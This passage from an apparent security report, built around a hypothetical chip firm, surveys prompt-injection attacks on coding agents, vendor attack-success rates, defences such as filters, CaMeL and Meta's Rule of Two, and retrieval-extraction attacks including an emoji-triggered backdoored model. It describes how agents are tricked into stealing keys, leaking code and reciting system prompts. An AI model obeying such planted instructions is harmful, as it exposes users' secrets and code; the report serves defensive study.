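Keeping the key off the disk takes one line in the workflow and had no downside in these tests, so it is worth doing in every project. It doesn't protect other keys, such as the one for Google's model. Restricting commands stops the tested thefts but not a corrupted review, because the agent can corrupt a review just by leaving something out. Removing Markdown files also removes legitimate documentation, and Google's tool can load commands from another type of file, a route the researchers did not test.

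The trusted-contributor rule stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, and the rule denies outsiders any service. Pellworth couldn't use it on a page that exists to answer customers. Requiring an employee to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the employee approves, nothing further restrains the agent. Removing the agent's power to merge helps prevent harmful automatic merges, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aims, and a person who relied on the agent's review would still be misled.

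These drops in task completion are rough estimates, since a fall from five to four is a single task. They come from settings that a project can change today, and design-level defences would affect task completion differently.

### From a stolen key to stolen code

*GitInject* measured stolen credentials and corrupted reviews, not loss of private code, which would usually take another step. The standard key opens the repository where the job runs, which outsiders can often read anyway. At Pellworth, it would open the public drivers but not the RTL. But the job might hold a broader key, as in GitLost. An attacker could also use a corrupted review to get a hostile change into the drivers, then wait for a Pellworth engineer to run them on a machine that can reach the designs. In one attack, an issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request led Cline's agent, running GPT-4o mini, to publish a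 list of the owner's private repositories.

The zeros in the model table are also weaker evidence than they look. Using the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, no successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43 per cent. An attack with that rate would fail every time in about one in 17 five-run tests. Similarly, five successes in five runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent.

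The researchers also changed one setting in Google's workflow to give it access to secrets when handling outsiders' pull requests. The theft of the Gemini key therefore applies to projects that chose this setting, which Google documents with a security warning. All the affected companies received the details before publication, so some of these attacks may no longer work.

### AIShellJack: agents on a developer's own computer

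In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a different setting, in which a developer uses a configuration file downloaded from someone else. Developers often do this to avoid writing out a programming language's conventions themselves. The team's test system, AIShellJack, put 314 malicious requests into files from a popular public collection. The requests covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The system then opened one of five real codebases in a popular coding tool, either Cursor or GitHub Copilot, asked the agent to tidy up the code, and recorded the commands the agent ran.

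When Cursor chose the model automatically, 67 to 84 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the codebase. The requests most relevant to proprietary code succeeded somewhat less often than the average reconnaissance request. Requests to gather data succeeded 77 per cent of the time, requests to steal credentials 68 per cent, and requests to send data out 56 per cent. The last figure is based on only nine requests, each tried on five codebases.

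The choice of tool mattered as much as the choice of model. On one codebase, attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69 per cent of the time in Cursor and 52 per cent in Copilot. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 77 and 41 per cent. A later article about the same experiments, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), calls prompt injection a fundamental architectural flaw. That is a fair description of the cause, but the gap between the two tools suggests that their makers can lower the success rate considerably.

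Liu and colleagues also varied the wording, using 20 of the requests. Changing what the developer asked for made little difference, with 17 to 19 attacks succeeding each time. But when they removed the attacker's framing of the command as a necessary part of the job, successes fell to one or none, so a careless attacker would have done far worse than the headline rate.

Two choices pushed that rate up. The researchers let both tools run commands without asking the developer, which they describe as common practice. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a matching command, even if it didn't finish the job. In a sample they checked by hand, about 90 per cent of the successes had been completed, which would reduce 84 per cent to roughly 75. The tests used 2025 versions of the tools, so the result is a poor guide to today's. The researchers also ran each test only once, and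 a repeat might have given somewhat different figures. The result is best read as a measure of what happened when a developer trusted a malicious file and had turned off confirmations.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Both studies used attacks that a small team had prepared. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants devised their own attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Its partners included leading developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, whose names the organisers hid.

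Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant control one piece of the material it would read. The 15 coding scenarios used real open-source projects, with the text planted in places such as comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it. This test is stricter than those in the other two studies, and it is sensible because a victim can respond to a theft that the agent reports.

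Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding scenarios, the overall rate was 2.5 per cent. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

These percentages are much lower than AIShellJack's partly because the attempts can include beginners' first ideas and experiments that participants never submitted for judging. Among the 67,634 submitted attempts, the overall success rate is nearly 13 per cent. Attacks can also succeed in many scenarios despite a low success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results.

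Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on real vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess much of that. The organisers had also asked developers to turn off their extra filters, which made attacks easier. But a skilled attacker could still succeed more often than the average over all attempts. Of the successful attacks that the researchers reran on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

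Some attacks also worked on many targets besides the original. One template, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant contributed every version. Of 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent also worked on each of the other models. An attacker who doesn't know which model Pellworth uses would therefore benefit from practising on the model that is hardest to attack.

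Gray Swan has kept running the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a new three-week contest against agents in the software that customers use, which should answer some of the doubts about realism.

### The rates that developers publish

AI developers report safety tests in system cards, documents that usually accompany a new model. The injection figures in these cards are more recent than most academic ones, but developers measure such different things that it would be a mistake to rank the companies by their figures.

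Anthropic publishes the most detail. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does, succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time on coding tasks against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09 per cent against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's card for Fable 5, notes that the test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5's latest successor on 9 November, so Fable 5 is no longer the current version.

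An earlier system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, gives success rates for both single and repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Pellworth should therefore be careful about applying the coding result to an agent that also browses the web.

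OpenAI's results are harder to compare. In another article, VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks with Anthropic's finding that 31.5 per cent of adaptive attempts succeeded in browser tests. OpenAI's score measures successful defences against a fixed set of attacks, while Anthropic's figure measures successes by an attacker who keeps adjusting. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate when the attack comes directly through chat and a higher one when it comes through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for a coding agent.

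Google gave no injection rate when it launched Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat. Google DeepMind had published results for earlier models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In an email test, SecurityWeek reports, one adaptive method that generates many attacks and keeps refining the promising ones succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, and the test did not involve code. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a 33 per cent attack success rate on AgentDojo, one of the simulations that missed most of GitInject's successful attacks.

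### From one attempt to a hundred

A small success rate per attempt can add up to a large risk over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If Fable 5's 0.41 per cent and Opus 4.8's 2.09 per cent are rates per attempt, the same calculation gives 34 per cent for Fable 5 and 88 per cent for Opus 4.8 after 100 attempts.

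Real attempts are not independent. In the Opus 4.6 test, a single attempt had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. The likely reason for the difference is that the single-attempt average combines easy scenarios, where attacks succeed almost at once, with hard ones, where they may never succeed.

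In an extreme case, attacks always succeed against one company in a hundred and never against the other 99. The average success rate is still 1 per cent. An attacker who picks one company and tries 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of success, because every attempt has the same result as the first. Trying once against each of 100 randomly chosen companies gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one victim. Repeated attempts therefore help a thief who will take any company's code much more than one who wants Pellworth's video designs.

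Learning has the opposite effect. Competition participants saw how the model responded and revised their text, and some reused templates that had already worked. Once an attacker has found a successful attack, the next attempt may have a 50 per cent or higher chance of working, whatever the average was before. Changing where the instruction is placed can matter even more. In GitInject's tests on GitHub, attacks that failed did so in all five runs, but moving the same instruction into a configuration file often made it succeed in all five.

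An attacker can do most of the trial and error in private, without the hostile issues and pull requests that leave a public trace and might warn the target. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow file, which often contains most of the prompt that the agent will receive. GitInject has a practice mode that rebuilds the prompt from this file and tries an attack on the model directly, in under five seconds per attempt. The researchers used it to develop a key-theft attack against GPT-4o before running it on GitHub. Pellworth could see only the one pull request that was likely to work, after the attacker had failed hundreds of times in private.

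## Which defences against prompt injection hold up?

Defences that depend on a model recognising planted instructions have mostly failed against attackers who keep adjusting their text. Designs that limit what a fooled model can do have held up much better, but they make the agent less useful. Ordinary access control, such as a key that opens only one repository, can prevent the worst thefts if the company is willing to give its agents less access than would be convenient.

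### Training, labels and filters

The simplest defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text. Developers can also train a model on examples of planted instructions until it learns to ignore them. A filter is a separate, usually small, model that checks incoming text and blocks or deletes anything that looks like an attack. These defences are all easy to add to an existing agent, and their makers have often reported that almost no attacks got through.

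Those reports mostly relied on fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. In the paper's main attack on agents, one language model writes a candidate text, the defended agent reads it, and another model scores how close it came to working. The first model uses the scores to write better candidates, for up to 800 attempts. The table gives results, as percentages, for simulated office tasks such as handling email and messages.

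| Defence added | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of a known attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of the adaptive attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of the adaptive attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
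| Protect AI (filter) | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

PIGuard blocked the known attack every time, but the adaptive attack beat it in 71 per cent of cases on Gemini. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. A filter like this might do even worse on bug reports, because customers fill them with legitimate instructions, such as installing a certain version and running a command to reproduce a crash.

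Training on known attacks worked no better. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent, which the adaptive attack raised to 96 per cent. Some successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step required by the user's task, so there was no obvious conflict for the model to detect. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, since the outside text must then have caused the call. Nasr and colleagues defeated it with text that told the model to act differently in the second run.

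People did even better than the automated attack. More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. The automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios that both faced. Still, the defences sometimes made attacks more laborious. In one challenge, MELON cut the share of submissions that fooled a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. That would deter a casual attacker, but Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1 per cent.

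These attackers had unusually good information. The automated attack, for instance, saw the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger attacking Pellworth would not. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in use, learns only how often the injected text succeeds, and gets six rounds to revise it. With agents running GPT-4o mini, this attacker still raised the success rate from 0 to 28 per cent against PIGuard and from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent against another filter, DataFilter.

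The choice of model mattered more than most of the filters. With no added defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the weaker attacker's instructions less than 4 per cent of the time in each of three groups of tasks. The developers' own training has clearly helped, as their published success rates also suggest. A company should choose a resistant model and may reasonably add a filter to catch crude attacks, but neither measure justifies giving an agent access to secrets.

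Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, attacks succeeded 17 per cent of the time when the user had specified the whole action, and 54 per cent when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, an attacker can write the planted text as an ordinary item on a to-do list, leaving nothing suspicious for the filter to detect. People want coding agents for requests such as "Fix the problem described in this issue", which is much closer to the second kind.

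### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers built on this idea in a system called CaMeL. Suppose an engineer at Pellworth asks a CaMeL agent to answer a customer's issue from the manual for the customer's board. The agent would work as follows:

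1. The privileged model reads the engineer's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the issue, finds out which manual it concerns, opens that manual, drafts an answer and posts it.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It stores the issue's text in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from the text, the quarantined model reads it and returns a value, such as the manual's name.
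4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and carries these labels over to anything the program derives from the value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the company's security policies.

An instruction hidden in the issue can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before the agent fetched the issue. The instruction can still corrupt a value. For example, the quarantined model might return the name of a confidential specification instead of a manual's, and the program would then open the specification and try to post its contents. Willison's original design did not prevent this. In CaMeL, the specification's label restricts it to staff, and a policy forbids staff-only material in public comments, so the interpreter blocks the post.

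CaMeL's security results are very good. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests on five models, no attack succeeded on banking or messaging tasks, and at most about 5 per cent succeeded on travel tasks. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because their attacks were bound to fail against it in most scenarios.

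CaMeL's usefulness is less clear, because reported completion rates vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the original completion rate on AgentDojo as 67 per cent. *SecureClaw* found that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30 per cent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran the banking tasks and found that it completed 18 of 48 with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. The later figures all come from teams with a competing design, who had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. *ToolFence* (2026), another competitor, found CaMeL much slower than filters and prompt changes, partly because the model has to write a whole program for each task.

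Averages hide how much the effect on task completion depends on the type of work. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL left the completion rate on travel tasks unchanged at 55 per cent but cut it from 95 to 24 per cent on messaging tasks. Many of the messaging tasks ask the agent to act on something a colleague or a website has written, and CaMeL restricts such actions. Coding is more like these tasks than like booking a hotel, because an agent fixing a bug usually has to read the code before it can decide what to do next, so it can't plan all its steps in advance.

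Other designs may interfere less with ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues also developed ROPE, which lets an agent take a sensitive action only if the important details trace back to the user. On a set of GitHub tasks with GPT-4o mini, it cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 43 per cent to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 65 to 60 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share fell from 35 to 20 per cent. The results are promising but far from conclusive, because the set appears to contain only 20 ordinary tasks and Ma and colleagues were testing their own design.

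### Where CaMeL's protection stops

CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. That works when the user is a Pellworth engineer, but on the public page the user is a stranger. If Pellworth passed customers' issues to the privileged model as requests, the plan would no longer be separate from untrusted data, and only the policies would protect the RTL. Pellworth would need to write the request itself, such as "answer this issue from the public manuals", and treat everything the customer wrote as data.

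A vague request can also undo the separation. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so the file's author gained control of the tools. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and an error in one could leak a secret.

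Tracking labels correctly is difficult too. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a public variable only if a secret meets some condition. If the condition fails, the variable stays the same and the interpreter leaves it labelled public, but its unchanged value reveals that the secret didn't meet the condition. An attacker would need the program to contain such code, which is unlikely if the privileged model wrote it from an honest request. Still, the example shows that CaMeL's guarantee is weaker than a mathematical proof.

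The guarantee also fails when protected agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system where a coordinating agent got data from a database agent and asked a third agent to email a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL, without security policies. The summary contained a planted instruction. The third agent trusted this instruction because it arrived in the coordinator's request, and also emailed the data to an outsider. On the team's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with each agent protected separately. Sending data between agents through a separate channel reduced the rate to zero. A company that uses several agents should therefore not assume that protecting each one protects the system, although the gap is small on average.

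### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

A company can apply the same principle without using CaMeL itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, including Willison's two-model design and CaMeL's program-writing approach.

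The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. An agent that sorts bug reports by choosing one of eight labels could work like this, and a hostile report could at worst get the wrong label. A second pattern has the agent fix its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Injected text then can't add new calls, but it can still corrupt the values they use. A third gives each document to a separate model with no tools and accepts only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. The last removes the user's words from the context window once the agent has acted on them, so that they can't influence the reply.

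For a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a strict version of the two-model design. The quarantined model reads outside code or documentation and converts it into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. The coding agent receives only this description. A planted instruction would be very unlikely to get through the conversion, but the agent would also lose the explanations and worked examples that make documentation useful.

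Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a test that is easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers damage, because an agent that can alter files but not communicate externally still has the third ability.

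One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can read and change production systems. To comply with the rule, it accepts only material that the company can trace to an author it trusts. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For instance, it could research something on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens private files. This prevents theft only if the agent can't send anything out later, and text it read on the web could still lead it to damage those files. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice.

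### Keys, networks and sandboxes

Much of the protection comes from access controls that predate language models. An access token limited to the public repository would have prevented the GitLost leak. This limit doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so attackers can't improve their chances by rewording the injected text.

Short-lived keys, which expire when the job ends, give a thief very little time to use them. This helps against attacks like CamoLeak, whose image channel was mainly useful for stealing keys. Microsoft also advises companies to use a separate key for each workflow and to watch for unusual use, which makes a stolen key easier to spot and cancel. None of these measures help if the agent itself opens the secret file and posts it.

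Restricting an agent's network access to a short list of approved sites blocks the fastest way to steal data, a direct upload to the attacker's server. But a coding agent usually needs access to GitHub, and the GitHub MCP attack leaked data through a public pull request there. Pellworth would also have to restrict where the agent can write on approved sites.

Companies can also run an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections a program can use, but the sandbox restricts only the tools that run inside it. Anthropic's GitHub workflow removed secret keys from the environment in which Claude ran commands, but the separate tool for reading files ran outside that sandbox. Microsoft's researchers used planted text to make Claude read a key through that tool and output it in a slightly altered form, which GitHub's scanner for leaked keys didn't recognise.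 Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files in May 2026, within a week of Microsoft's report. Some popular agents also have their sandboxes off by default, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

### How carefully do people approve?

Human approval is the usual fallback when an agent needs more access than these rules allow, but there is little direct evidence on how well it works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta warns of users who confirm without thinking, but neither gives a measured error rate. Willison reports that CaMeL's designers also worry about user fatigue, and he points to Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jetlagged. We can't infer much about the average engineer from one expert's mistake, but it is a good reason not to treat approval as a guarantee.

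Even an alert reviewer may not have enough information to judge. In GitLost, a reviewer who saw only the agent's draft reply would have had to know that one passage came from a private repository. An approval screen that showed the source of each passage would make this much easier, and CaMeL's labels could supply that information. Attackers can also avoid the approval step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked agent that adds a reference to a malicious package in the code instead of downloading the package itself. The developer may then install it when the program fails to build.

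Asking for approval less often would probably help. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read public or openly shared material freely, asking for a quick confirmation before changes inside the user's own environment, and requiring approval from more than one source for anything irreversible or externally visible. At Pellworth, an engineer might then approve a few public replies a day instead of every command. This is sensible, but it still depends on someone noticing when a reply is wrong.

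### What Pellworth's agent would have to give up

Pellworth's present agent has all three of Meta's properties, so the company should split it in two. A public agent would read customers' issues and have credentials only for the public driver repository. An internal agent would work on the RTL, read only what the company's engineers have written, and have no internet access. Pellworth would use an injection-resistant model for both agents and filter the public agent's input, but the secrecy of the RTL wouldn't depend on either measure.

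| Work | Can it run unattended? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sort customers' bug reports | Yes | The agent chooses from a fixed list of labels |
| Answer questions from the public manuals | Yes | The agent can reach nothing secret |
| Propose a driver fix | Yes, but an employee must accept it | A hostile report could lead the agent to add a security flaw |
| Edit RTL and run simulations for staff | Yes | No outside text comes in and nothing goes out |
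| Use new third-party code or web pages while working on RTL | No | Outside text would reach an agent that can open the designs |
| Find out whether a customer's crash comes from the chip's logic, and reply | No | The job needs a stranger's text, the RTL and a public answer |

The last job is the most serious loss, because an agent that understands both the drivers and the chips would probably save the most time there. Pellworth could recover some of it with a form. A quarantined model would read the customer's report and fill in the board, the driver version and an error code, each from a fixed list. The internal agent would investigate using only the form and report to an engineer, who would write the public reply. A planted instruction could then do little more than choose the wrong error code. But the useful clue in a bug report is often a detail the form has no field for, such as that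 the crash happens only after the laptop has been asleep, and the engineer would have to pass that on by hand.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he warned that this may never be fully fixed and advised companies to concentrate on reducing the harm. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports his advice to treat models as "confusable deputies", assistants that an outsider can trick into misusing their authority.

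AI developers tend to describe the problem as unsolved, which leaves more hope of a solution. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" but intends its rule only as a stopgap until research makes reliable detection possible. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke every defence they tested but still hope that better testing will lead to reliable ones. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger's commentary, says some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still think the problem can be fixed. It names nobody, so it is poor evidence of either company's position.

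The two camps are partly answering different questions. The NCSC's claim is about the model, and results from training and filtering so far support it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, but they think agents built for a specific job can be secure. Work from 2026 strengthens the case for secure specialised agents. Garby and colleagues built an agent framework with computer-checked proofs of how labelled information can flow through it. An agent built on it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks and completed about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL reduced usefulness less for stronger models, so secure designs may sacrifice less usefulness as models improve.

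The two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent suggest what kind of attack will remain despite defences. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a fraudulent request. The agent did what its user wanted with the information it had. Blocking untrusted files from directing payments would have stopped the fraud, but it would also have stopped the agent from making legitimate payments this way. Pellworth's public agent has the same problem whenever a customer asks for a change to a driver, because honest and harmful requests can come from the same kind of stranger through the same channel. Labels can keep the RTL out of the agent's reply, but someone still has to judge whether the change is a good idea.

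## How can an assistant that searches internal files give up confidential designs?

An assistant that searches internal files can reveal confidential designs if a user prompts it to repeat the passages it has found, or if an outsider plants a document containing instructions that the model follows when the search retrieves it. Splitting Pellworth's coding agent in two would not protect the company's Verilog assistant from either attack, because the assistant is a separate system. It answers licensees from an index that also holds staff-only specifications.

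### From a document to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, software first cuts documents into passages. A small model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. Many systems also match exact words, which suits chip documents because engineers often search for the name of a signal or command.

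IBM has built an assistant like this for its chip designers. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (Shi, Kazda and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of 14,000 documents, including design guides and command references, cut into about 200,000 passages of 2,000 characters. Each question retrieves the ten closest passages, or about 20,000 characters, which is more than the 12,000-character RTL file that was too long for CamoLeak's image channel. An attacker wants the text of these passages, though the assistant normally shows the user only an answer based on them.

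### Asking for the passages back

The attacker may be a licensee or an employee who is authorized to use the assistant. A typical attack query has one part that steers the search towards the material the attacker wants and another that tells the model to reproduce whatever the search found.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* that early systems would copy out retrieved text when told to. They gave ten open models an index of 1,165 Wikipedia articles, all too recent to have been in the models' training data. Then they sent 230 general-knowledge questions, each with an instruction to copy the retrieved text. On a scale where 100 means a perfect copy, the models scored between 46 and 99. Training models to follow instructions makes them more useful as assistants, but it also made them leak more, raising their scores by an average of 66 points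 over the same models without that training.

The researchers next tried 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build by uploading files. The simple instruction failed, but a request that invoked the assistant's file-search tool worked on all 25. Seventeen leaked on the first query and the other eight on the second, at about 750 words per query.

With 100 queries, the team recovered 41 per cent of a 77,000-word book from one GPT and 3 per cent of a 1,569,000-word collection from another. The collection leaked more text despite the lower percentage, about 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the book. A large index slows an attempt to steal everything, but it gives little protection to a particular document if the thief knows what to ask about.

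In a test on a version of Llama 3, telling the model not to repeat its context reduced the share of text the attack recovered only slightly, from 88.9 to 87.6 per cent. Changing how the model handles the order of text in its context window helped more, because the model then gave less weight to the attacker's final instruction. Even with both measures, the attack recovered 52 per cent of the text.

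### What newer tests add

A different team, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), has since compared six of the main attacks under the same conditions. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* tests them on stores of medical conversations, company emails, fiction and encyclopedia entries. The table shows the percentage of items retrieved by each attack that were new, which falls when an attack keeps finding the same passages. It does not show how much of the store the attacker recovered. The last column adds a defence that discards passages with a low similarity to the query.

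| Attack | How it chooses queries | New items, no defence (%) | New items, similarity threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TT | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| R-TK | Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| R-EB | Token strings that imitate the numbers of random ordinary sentences | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| DGEA | Token strings aimed as far as possible from passages already found | 60.9 | 24.0 |
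| CopyBreak | New topics, alternating with text likely to sit next to passages already found | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | Ordinary-looking questions on topics that have already produced answers | 24.5 | 31.3 |

DGEA does best without a defence, but its queries are not natural language and match the stored passages weakly, so the threshold removes many of its results. It also works poorly if the attacker doesn't know which embedding model the company uses. IKEA is a more realistic threat to Pellworth because its questions look like a licensee's and the threshold didn't reduce its share of new items. Raising the threshold far enough stopped nearly every attack, but the search then missed much of what honest users needed.

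A filter that blocks queries that obviously try to copy text also stopped most of the attacks, but not IKEA. Because IKEA disguises its intention, it gets paraphrases instead of exact text. On a set of Vietnamese medical questions, the two attacks that asked for a copy got almost perfect copies, while IKEA's answers shared only about 2 per cent of their wording with the originals. Instructing the model to summarise reduced the overlap for R-TK from 100 to 4 per cent on that set, but only from 61 to 36 per cent on a Chinese one.

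Preventing exact copies protects a chip company's RTL better than it protects its specifications. A paraphrase of RTL may reveal the general method, but it won't run through synthesis. A rival can still learn from a paraphrased specification how many processing units the next chip has, or when it is due.

These tests used GPT-4o and other older models, and none of the document stores held code or chip designs. Newer models may be much more likely to refuse crude requests to copy documents, but there is less reason to expect them to refuse IKEA's questions, because those contain no suspicious instruction.

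A company that runs an open model on its own servers also has to trust whoever trained it. In *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a dishonest supplier trains a model to output the retrieved documents in scrambled form whenever a question contains a certain emoji, and the attacker then unscrambles them. This worked in 58 to 100 per cent of tests, and three detection methods lowered the rate by at most 10 percentage points. On the source-code dataset, however, models not trained to leak already met the test's definition of a leak 40 to 44 per cent of the time, probably because a normal answer about code reuses much of what the search found. The attacker must also be able to question the assistant, which any Pellworth licensee can do.

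### Private methods in the system prompt

Some companies write their own rules or methods into the system prompt. Pellworth might include the rules its engineers use to choose between two circuit structures, so that the assistant gives licensees good advice. This text is easier to reach than an indexed document because it is in the context window for every question, so the attacker doesn't need to steer the search.

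Qi, Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompts of all the GPTs they tried. One prompt revealed which books the assistant held. The prompts also described the file-search tool, and the researchers used that description to design their attack on the documents. The tests date from March 2024, so they are weak evidence about how often today's models would refuse. But a system prompt is still a poor place for a secret, because only the model's behaviour protects it.

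Pellworth could put its rules in an ordinary program that the model calls with a description of the licensee's circuit. The program would return only a recommendation. A licensee might still work out some of the rules from many recommendations, but could not get the model to recite them.

### EchoLeak: an email that the search finds

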